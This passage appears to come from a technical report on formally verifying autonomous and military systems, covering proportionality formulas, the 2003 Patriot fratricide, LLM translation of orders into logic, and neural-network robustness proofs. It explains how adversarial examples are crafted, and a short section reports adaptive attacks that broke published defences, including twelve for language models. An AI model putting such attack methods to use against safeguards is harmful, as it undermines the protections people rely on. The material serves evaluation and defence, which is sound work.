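Written rules often let a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, which classical logic does not allow. For example, a contact with a civil code counts as civilian until new information shows that it is on an attack run. Similarly, most rules in the UK Highway Code lapse in an emergency but a few do not, according to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022). *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) tags each compliance rule with a type, such as obligation, permission or prohibition, and stores the exceptions as separate rules. Exceptions need as much scrutiny as the rules they modify, because an airliner descending to land would lose its protection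 if "attack run" were defined too broadly.

### The law of armed conflict in formulas

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, attach legal tests to the steps of NATO's targeting procedure and single out three. The first, from Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacker to choose the target with the least expected harm to civilians when several offer a similar military advantage. The second, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected advantage. The third, minimisation, requires the option with the best feasible ratio of advantage to harm.

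The model gives each option d two scores: M(d), its expected military advantage, and C(d), the expected well-being of civilians, which falls as harm rises. Both are averages over the possible results, weighted by probability. The Article 57(3) test accepts an option if no other has the same M and a higher C. But "the same" is stricter than the law's "similar". Two scores with several decimal places will almost never be equal, so the test would almost never reject an option unless someone added a tolerance.

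The proportionality formula has a worse problem. As printed, an option passes if

M(d) ≤ p × C(d),

where p is a fixed coefficient. Suppose p is 10 and two options do the same harm, giving each a C of 0.5. The limit is then 5, so an option with an advantage of 4 passes and one with an advantage of 6 fails. The law runs the other way, since a greater advantage cannot make the same harm more excessive. Zurek and colleagues describe the test correctly in words, and their minimisation formula multiplies the two scores, which gives the right direction. Yet a program could obey the printed inequality in every case, and a proof could confirm that it did.

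Correcting the formula would not settle where the scores come from. The model assumes a function that removes unlawful targets, and its inventors consider the scoring, not the reasoning that follows, to be the main difficulty. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would have judged in the circumstances. Software could imitate that judgement with a model trained on cases that people have scored, but the legal test would then depend on another learned component.

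Armed forces sometimes set a numerical limit on acceptable civilian harm in advance. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes one from US practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. Such a limit is easy to write in logic, but whoever sets it must judge beforehand how much harm is acceptable, based on the conditions they expect.

The duty to take "feasible precautions" is hard to formalise for a different reason. A program can prove that it took every precaution on a list, but no list can include every precaution that would have been feasible in a situation nobody foresaw. Civilian rules raise the same difficulty. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates parts of the Highway Code into a logical form of English, including the rule "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off", and notes that some terms like "safe gap" need extra rules drawn from common sense. *Fuzzy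 Representation of Norms* (2026) proposes degrees of truth, so that a gap could be safe to degree 0.7. This is closer to how people talk, but someone still has to decide how many metres make a gap safe to degree 0.7 and what degree is enough for the car to move.

The ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations such as proportionality, and that technical indicators can inform but never replace them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which machines execute rules of engagement and the commander's intent as clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some classes of engagement, each designated officer must separately allow the use of force:

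engage → allow₁ ∧ allow₂.

This protects against one compromised component, but much less so if both officers are looking at the same wrong label. The proposal illustrates a mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

On this evidence, the parts of the law and the rules of engagement that can be expressed well in logic are the ones a staff officer could already put on a checklist: boundaries, times, required approvals, prohibited weapons and lists of protected sites.

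### A rule about a school bus

Grosof's slides for CLARA give an example of a guardrail: "don't target if too close to school bus". He wants such guardrails built into models instead of added on the outside. A first attempt at a formula, for every possible target x and every bus b, is

G(bus(b) ∧ distance(x, b) < D → ¬target(x)).

Someone has to choose the distance D and decide whether an empty, parked bus counts. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so a system that checks the rule only at the moment of decision can obey it and still endanger the bus.

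Suppose that the designers settle all this, and a proof shows that the program never breaks the rule. As with contacts marked civilian, the proof covers only the buses that a detector has labelled. If a bus is really too close in 1 per cent of cases, and the detector misses 2 per cent of those, then

P(bus too close and missed) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

In about 2 cases in 10,000, the program may go ahead against the rule's intent even though the logical check shows compliance. Anyone who audited only the program's log would find no violations.

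The rule is still worth having, because without it 100 in 10,000 cases would be dangerous. Designers can reduce the dangerous cases further by making the detector more cautious. If they cut the missed buses to 0.5 per cent and accept false alarms in 10 per cent of the cases without a bus, the dangerous cases fall to 0.5 in 10,000, but there are 990 needless holds. They can also train the detector and the rules together in the hope of improving the labels. All these numbers depend on where the system is used. A detector trained on yellow American buses might miss 60 per cent of the white minibuses that take children to school elsewhere. That would mean 60 dangerous cases in 10,000, even though the rule would be unchanged and its proof still valid.

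Grounding rules in facts is easier for a bank than for a missile battery. Grosof cites a pilot that encoded Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve regulation, as rules. He gives rough figures of a thousand times the speed and a hundredth of the false alarms of the mostly manual practice of 2015. A bank already has many of the facts such rules need in its own records, whereas a missile battery has no record of what is approaching it.

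### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's rules had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically) and got no answer.

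The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the track met all the classification criteria and that the crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. A separate US Central Command report also found that they had followed the rules, according to FlightGlobal. Much simplified, the classification rule was

missile-like path(c) ∧ ¬reply(c) ⇒ missile(c).

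Both conditions were unreliable. The criteria for a missile-like path covered many types of anti-radiation missile used worldwide, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The missing reply was also poor evidence. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Inferring "not friendly" from "no reply received" is a form of what logic programmers call negation as failure, and it is valid only if every friendly aircraft would have replied.

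If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft changed course. New information can change a defeasible conclusion in this way, but the change helps only if it comes before anyone acts on the conclusion.

The Defense Science Board (2005), in a summary of its study of Patriot's performance, counted two incidents in which Patriots fired on coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A rule that misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile would therefore have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

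The same system engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, at least eight successfully. According to the Defense Science Board, its largely automatic protocol would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq, and the board recommended more operator control. Hand-written rules can therefore also suffer from distribution shift when they were written for a different kind of war. Investigators could trace the Tornado's loss to the broad criteria, the missing codes and the hidden fault only after the deaths.

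### Translating written orders into formulas

Few people can write temporal logic, and orders are written in ordinary language, so researchers have tried using language models to translate them. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, without giving it worked examples. The model got the meaning right in 49. In one case it translated "unless" as a plain "not" when the requirement meant "until".

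Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on 15 requirements, giving each model two worked examples in the prompt and five attempts per requirement. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. At least one of the five attempts was correct for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, but this helps only if someone can recognise the correct translation. The benchmark is small, and developers have since released stronger models, so the kinds of error are more informative than the ranking.

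One of the hardest requirements has a naval flavour. It allows a manual override except during EMCON (emission control, when a ship restricts its transmissions) and HERO (precautions against radio energy setting off ordnance). Only 17 per cent of first attempts were right. A typical wrong answer, slightly simplified, was

G(automatic mode ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO → override allowed).

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. During EMCON the left side is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system allows an override. The formula expresses the permission but omits the prohibition, which would be G(EMCON ∨ HERO → ¬override allowed). The models did almost as badly on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, often translating only half of it. They correctly translated a longer requirement, about retrying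 a failed connection until one of several things happened, every time.

Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that permissions, exclusions and differences between roles cause more trouble in translation than length does. Rules of engagement consist largely of permissions, exclusions and roles, so the models' average score on ordinary software requirements probably overstates how well they would translate rules of engagement.

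A formula with the right structure can also be useless if its symbols refer to nothing. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives its translator a list of everything the system can name, sorted by type. A small network first picks the action, such as "deliver", and then chooses only among objects and places of the right type. The resulting formulas were logically equivalent to the reference ones in 95.5 per cent of cases, 1.4 times the best earlier result. The method connects the words of an order to the system's vocabulary, but it does not connect that vocabulary to sensor data, which is the task the school-bus detector fails at.

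Several kinds of check catch bad translations:

- Feasibility. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a filter that finds the parts of a translated command that a vehicle cannot carry out and generates feedback about them. A wrong command that the vehicle can carry out passes.
- Verification during training. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, reward the translator when a verifier accepts its output, and use the verifier again as a filter in operation.
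- Diagnosis of misses. When *PolicyGuard* (2026)'s review engine overlooks a breach of an organisation's policy, a language model works out whether the fault lies in the formula or in how the system read the facts. A Patriot inquiry has to separate the same two things.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a statistical guarantee. Their system translates each formula back into English and has a language model compare the result with the original instruction. It also repeats the translation several times and measures how often the formulas agree. The two results form a suspicion score, and the system declines to answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, sets that threshold so that

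P(the system accepts a formula and the formula is wrong) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration instructions and an α of 1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong formulas from the calibration set. The guarantee limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, including those the system declines. If the system accepted only 5 per cent of instructions, one in five accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the bound. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration set, so a separate screen tries to remove those that do not.

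In a test with GPT-5.2 and a temporal logic with time limits, each of the suspicion score's two parts ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was about 87 per cent on a spatial logic with a specially trained translator.

All these methods depend on an order having a correct translation into logic. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on military planning, describes an earlier stage, in which staff work out the tasks and constraints that an order implies. Two sound analyses of the same order may differ, and if staff miss a constraint at this stage, the error carries through the whole plan.

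### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, and similar methods work on software. In the workflow of *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an AI agent proposes the intermediate steps of a proof about a program, and a verifier checks each one. The agent's mistakes cannot make the proof invalid, because a sound verifier never accepts a faulty step. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) credits this division of labour for a score of 95 per cent on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems.

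Suppose a team needs 20 days to write a specification and 80 to prove that its program meets it. If AI cuts the proof to one day, writing the specification grows from 20 per cent of the work to about 95 per cent. The specification also becomes the most likely source of a serious mistake, because no verifier can compare a formula with an intention that exists only in a commander's head. A second AI model could judge whether the two match, but the assurance would again be statistical. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* calls the translation step a "front-end bottleneck" because a planner will follow a wrong specification just as it would a right one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) treats a claim of correctness as relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the modelled actions.

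A good counterargument is that easily produced proofs make specifications easier to debug. An engineer can use a prover to check whether the override formula ever permits an override during EMCON, or whether a greater military advantage can ever make an attack fail the proportionality test. Either check would have exposed the error at once. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that identifies the requests a cloud-computing access policy allows and summarises them for people. On the hardest part of a review task, it raised users' accuracy from 39 to 93 per cent. Language models alone explained such policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough.

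Writing a specification can also expose a bad assumption. If someone had written "every friendly aircraft replies to IFF" as a premise of the Patriot rules, others could have objected with good reason. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

On balance, when proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck for requirements about a system's own conduct, such as approvals, boundaries and overrides. People can ease this bottleneck if they think of the right questions and know the operation well enough to judge the answers. Easy proofs help much less with grounding, which means linking the specification's terms to what the sensors detect. Nobody can write "this picture shows a school bus" as a condition on pixels, so a prover has no statement to prove. Engineers can write narrower requirements, such as that small changes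 to a given picture must not change the detector's answer.

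## Proving properties of a neural network

Local robustness means that small changes to a given input, such as a picture of a school bus, do not change the label the network assigns. The property involves only the network's input numbers and output label, so it can be stated completely for a prover to check.

Let x be an input, such as the list of brightness values in an image, and let N(x) be the label that the network gives it. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

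N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Each pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. Images usually have 256 brightness levels, scaled from 0 to 1, so setting ε to 1/255 lets every pixel change by one level, which nobody would notice. If the network outputs a number, such as a steering angle, that number must change by no more than a stated amount.

The definition covers stability but not correctness. A classifier that labels an image of an airliner as a fighter, and gives every nearby image the same label, is locally robust at that image.

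### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input within the radius that gets a different label. Researchers described such inputs for deep networks in 2013, and simple arithmetic explains much of the effect. A grey image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 inputs. Suppose a neuron gives each of them a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level and lowers all the others by one. Each change moves the weighted sum by only 0.00004, but together they move it by

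12,544 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.49,

which can easily carry it across a threshold. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.004. Tests with random noise therefore say little about what a deliberate attack can do.

Attackers commonly use projected gradient descent against deep networks. The attack program computes which small change to the image would increase the network's error fastest, makes that change, moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. It then starts again from other random points in the range.

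For years, researchers proposed defences and tested them by running known attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the defences they examined, which had been published at leading machine-learning conferences, by designing attacks for each one. Most of the inventors had tried this on their own defences, but not hard enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Tramèr and Carlini also worked on, broke 12 defences for language models, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

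A proof of local robustness rules out every attack within the radius, including those that nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed attack shows only that this particular attack doesn't work.

### Turning neurons into constraints

The neuron introduced earlier, a = max(0, w·x + b), applies a function that engineers call ReLU (rectified linear unit) to a weighted sum. To reason about it, a solver uses two variables, z for the weighted sum and a for the output. The equation z = w·x + b is linear. The ReLU adds a choice between two cases:

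- active: z ≥ 0 and a = z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0

An engineer writes these constraints for every neuron, then adds the permitted range of the inputs and the negation of the property. To prove that an output never exceeds 0.25, for example, the solver looks for a solution in which it does. If no solution exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on its input values.

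Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and the standard simplex method handles those efficiently. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers compute bounds that let them skip nearly all of these.

### Bounds and cases in a small example

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network that computes

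y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.25.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for the second ReLU. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 0.4, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method bounds each ReLU separately, but the two cannot both be positive, since x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂.

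Splitting into cases recovers that fact:

1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 0.2.

So y ≤ 0.2 in every case, and the property holds. A verifier can instead split the inputs rather than the neurons. Halving both input ranges produces four boxes, and interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 0.2 in each.

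Linear relaxation often makes splitting unnecessary. Instead of replacing each ReLU's output by a range of numbers, the verifier encloses it between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Write z for x₁ − x₂ in the example. The upper lines are 0.5z + 0.1 for the first ReLU and −0.5z + 0.1 for the second. When the verifier adds them, the terms in z cancel and leave y ≤ 0.2, with no splitting at all. The lines preserve the connection between the two neurons that the intervals discarded.

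Relaxation does not always give the exact answer. Consider

t = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.1)

over the same range of z. Its true maximum is 0.1, at z = 0.1. Intervals give t ≤ 0.2. Relaxation needs an upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second, and the best choice of slope, α = 1/4, gives t ≤ 0.15. To prove t ≤ 0.12, a verifier has to split on the sign of z. For negative z, both ReLUs are 0. For positive z, the first ReLU is exactly z, and a lower line of slope 1/2 for the second gives t ≤ z − (z − 0.1) = 0.1.

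Modern verifiers repeat these steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise, they search for a counterexample and, if they find none, split one neuron or one input range and try again on each part. In the name of the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, the α stands for the slopes, which the tool tunes automatically, and the β for a method of carrying the results of splits into the bounds.

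All these methods are sound in principle, because they never underestimate what the network can do. Bounds alone are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true property, as the intervals did. According to Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, no fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete for all ordinary programs. ReLU networks are a more restricted class, and each has a finite number of cases. A verifier that can split every neuron will therefore eventually settle any question expressed in linear constraints, although it may take too long to be practical.

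### The aircraft-avoidance study

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. So they trained 45 small neural networks, which together took up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of tests can cover every position and speed in a continuous range.

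Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of those networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score. Earlier dedicated tools could handle networks with about 20 hidden neurons.

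Reluplex extends the simplex method. It lets a ReLU's two variables temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed. It also tightens the bounds on every variable as it runs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

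| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
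| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option for a distant intruder, failed for 35 networks. The researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice. The failed proof had therefore revealed an error in the specification.

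The study also tested local robustness at five points. At one point, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours for a radius of 0.1, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Another point had adversarial examples at a radius of 0.05 but none at 0.025.

These proofs have two limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee that its proofs are sound. The properties also cover only the network's advice. Whether an aircraft that follows this advice avoids a collision depends on how the network and the aircraft behave together over time.

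### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in July 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds for each query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The hardware was also better than in 2017, so the improvement is not due to the methods alone.

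In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 per cent. Its results on a selection of the benchmarks show how much depends on the kind of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
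| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the benchmark organisers removed images that a basic method could already verify. The remaining images are harder than average, so these shares are not success rates for typical images.

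The difficulty of a proof depends on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the region, and on how tightly straight lines enclose the network's functions. Size alone is a poor guide. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its queries changed only one pixel. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, multiply internal values together, and straight lines enclose these products less tightly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

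Verifiers can now fully analyse small networks with a few inputs. They can also settle most robustness questions about image classifiers with a few million parameters at very small radii, usually within a couple of minutes. On a simplified object detector, α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 images that at least one predicted box would keep identifying the same object. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than the networks in the competition.

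An engineering team without specialist knowledge may achieve much less. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road in a camera image. Two verifiers could not process its layers, one stopped with an error and one gave no answer. A fifth produced bounds, but they were almost useless. When each pixel could change by a quarter of a brightness level, the bounds on the road's horizontal position were 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. Bukhari and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity, but a tool that computes loose bounds would also give a wide range for a stable network. Newer tools support more kinds of layer, so a team repeating the exercise now would probably do better.

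### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is itself a program and can contain bugs. Aviation regulators accept formal proofs as evidence about software, and the DO-178C standard emphasises sound methods. Urban and Miné add that these methods must remain sound when arithmetic is rounded. Few network verifiers meet this requirement, especially when they run on the graphics processors that make them fast.

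The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample in the main track. α,β-CROWN had one, and an early-stage tool had 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

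That record is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, the organisers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples from the transformer benchmark. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, but a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score as ACT. According to its description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

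Rounding causes further problems. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

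### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The search for a counterexample belongs to NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Katz and colleagues showed that the search is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete, into a search for a counterexample.

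A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. To turn it into a network, use one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not B" as 1 − B. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and c is 1; otherwise c is 0. The sum of the c's of all the clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true, so checking whether the network's output can reach that number is the same as solving the formula.

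One gap remains, because a network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. With every variable at 0.5, every clause would count as true. The paper adds a component to exclude such values, but as printed it gives 0 for an input of 0.5, which its own limits allow. A different component closes the gap: require that

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this holds only at the two ends. Sälzer and Lange published a repaired proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

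A method that settled every such query in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size) would therefore let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP problem. The result concerns the worst case, and queries about real networks are often easier. Four tools in the competition settled all 100 of its random 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables and were written as networks.

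### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness does not say how slow the best method must be. For that, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations that their AI models had found. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like

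exp(n/√log n).

This is slower than any polynomial but faster than the hypothesis allowed. The improvement is small at realistic sizes. Ignoring constants, the algorithm divides the exponent by about 2.4 for 300 variables and by 3.7 for a million.

Network verification is still known to be NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT never used the hypothesis. But some claims about the minimum time any verifier needs have lost their support. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, concluded that if the hypothesis holds, enumerating the cases is close to the best possible method for several problems about shallow networks. Such conclusions may still be true, but they need a new argument. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers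 assumed the hypothesis.

The new algorithm is unlikely to speed up verifiers soon. To use it, an engineer would have to translate a network into a 3-SAT formula, with many logical variables for each number in the calculation. If a network with 300 ReLUs became a formula with a million variables, the exponent would be about 270,000, compared with 300 for trying every combination of active and inactive neurons. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, says he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. Still, theorists have lost a reason to believe that much faster verifiers are impossible.

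### Whether a pixel radius describes "the same scene"

The main objection to local robustness is that a small radius around one image does not cover ordinary changes in viewing conditions, and faster verifiers would not fix this. A commander who asks whether a detector will recognise the bus in the same scene means from a slightly different angle, at dusk, or through dust. If the camera moves sideways by even one pixel, a point on the edge of the bus can change from black to white, which is 255 times the change that a radius of 1/255 permits.

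The radius can also include images of a different scene. Suppose a distant boat covers four pixels and is ten brightness levels brighter than the sea. A radius of 5/255 permits an image in which the boat is five levels darker and the sea five levels brighter, so the boat has vanished. A network that still reports a boat in that image is wrong, but its error satisfies the robustness requirement.

Each proof also concerns only one image. Bukhari and colleagues conclude from their experiment that engineers can usually verify only points in the data they already have, which gives no real guarantee for unseen data. A developer can report that 66 per cent of test images have a proof, but that figure is a statistic that, like any other test result, depends on conditions staying the same.

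Engineers can also verify a classifier against semantic perturbations, which are changes that have a meaning in the world, such as a rotation of the camera. They place a program or a second network in front of the classifier that produces an image from a few parameters, and then prove that the label stays the same for every parameter value in a range. In one competition benchmark, a network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 queries and proved 64 of them. Another benchmark combines a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a network that generates its camera view from the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools settled all 60 of its queries.

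This is closer to what people mean, but so far the ranges can be tiny. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the best tools proved 93 of 100 queries about camera movement, but example limits were a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which an ordinary vibration would exceed. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images with mud on the lens, the guarantee doesn't cover mud, so someone has to check the generator against the real world, as they would a detector.

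Certified training addresses a different part of the objection, that the provable radius is too small. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs over the whole region around the example, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. The resulting network is easier to verify because its bounds are tighter.

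Such networks lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and 66.0 per cent were both correct and provably robust. At 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A detector that is wrong on more than four in ten unaltered images would be useless for most tactical purposes, however robust it was. These networks are also slow to verify. Across six of them, including wider variants and networks for TinyImageNet, 5 per cent of 60,000 queries were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, far longer than many tactical decisions allow.

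A pixel radius has a clear meaning against an opponent who can tamper slightly with sensor data. If a verifier proves robustness at the image the system received, then the original image, which lies within the same radius, would have had the same label. The proof does not require the original image. However, an opponent who paints a vehicle or covers it with a net is not limited to small pixel changes.

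The objection is much weaker when a network's inputs are physical quantities. "An intruder within this distance, approaching at this speed" is close to what a pilot would say, and the ACAS Xu proofs cover every such situation in a stated range, not only those near a recorded example. Designers who want strong proofs can therefore apply learning to tracks (the positions and speeds of contacts) instead of raw images. The proofs then depend on the sensors and tracking software measuring the contacts correctly.

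## Proving and enforcing safety in the system around a neural network

The ACAS Xu proofs cover a network's advice at a single moment, but each turn the aircraft makes changes the situation the network responds to next. Engineers call this a closed loop. Sensors measure the vehicle's state, a controller picks a command, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again. A requirement such as "the vehicle stays on the taxiway" applies to the whole loop. Engineers can prove before use that the loop meets the requirement, or add a component that enforces it during use.

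### Every state the vehicle can reach

Reachability analysis starts from the set of states in which a vehicle might begin. It computes the set of states the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the requirement holds for every possible run.

Suppose a vehicle follows a centre line, and let e be its offset from the line in metres. A camera and a network estimate the offset with an error δ of at most 0.4 metres either way, and at each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset. Then

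new e = e − 0.5(e + δ) = 0.5e − 0.5δ.

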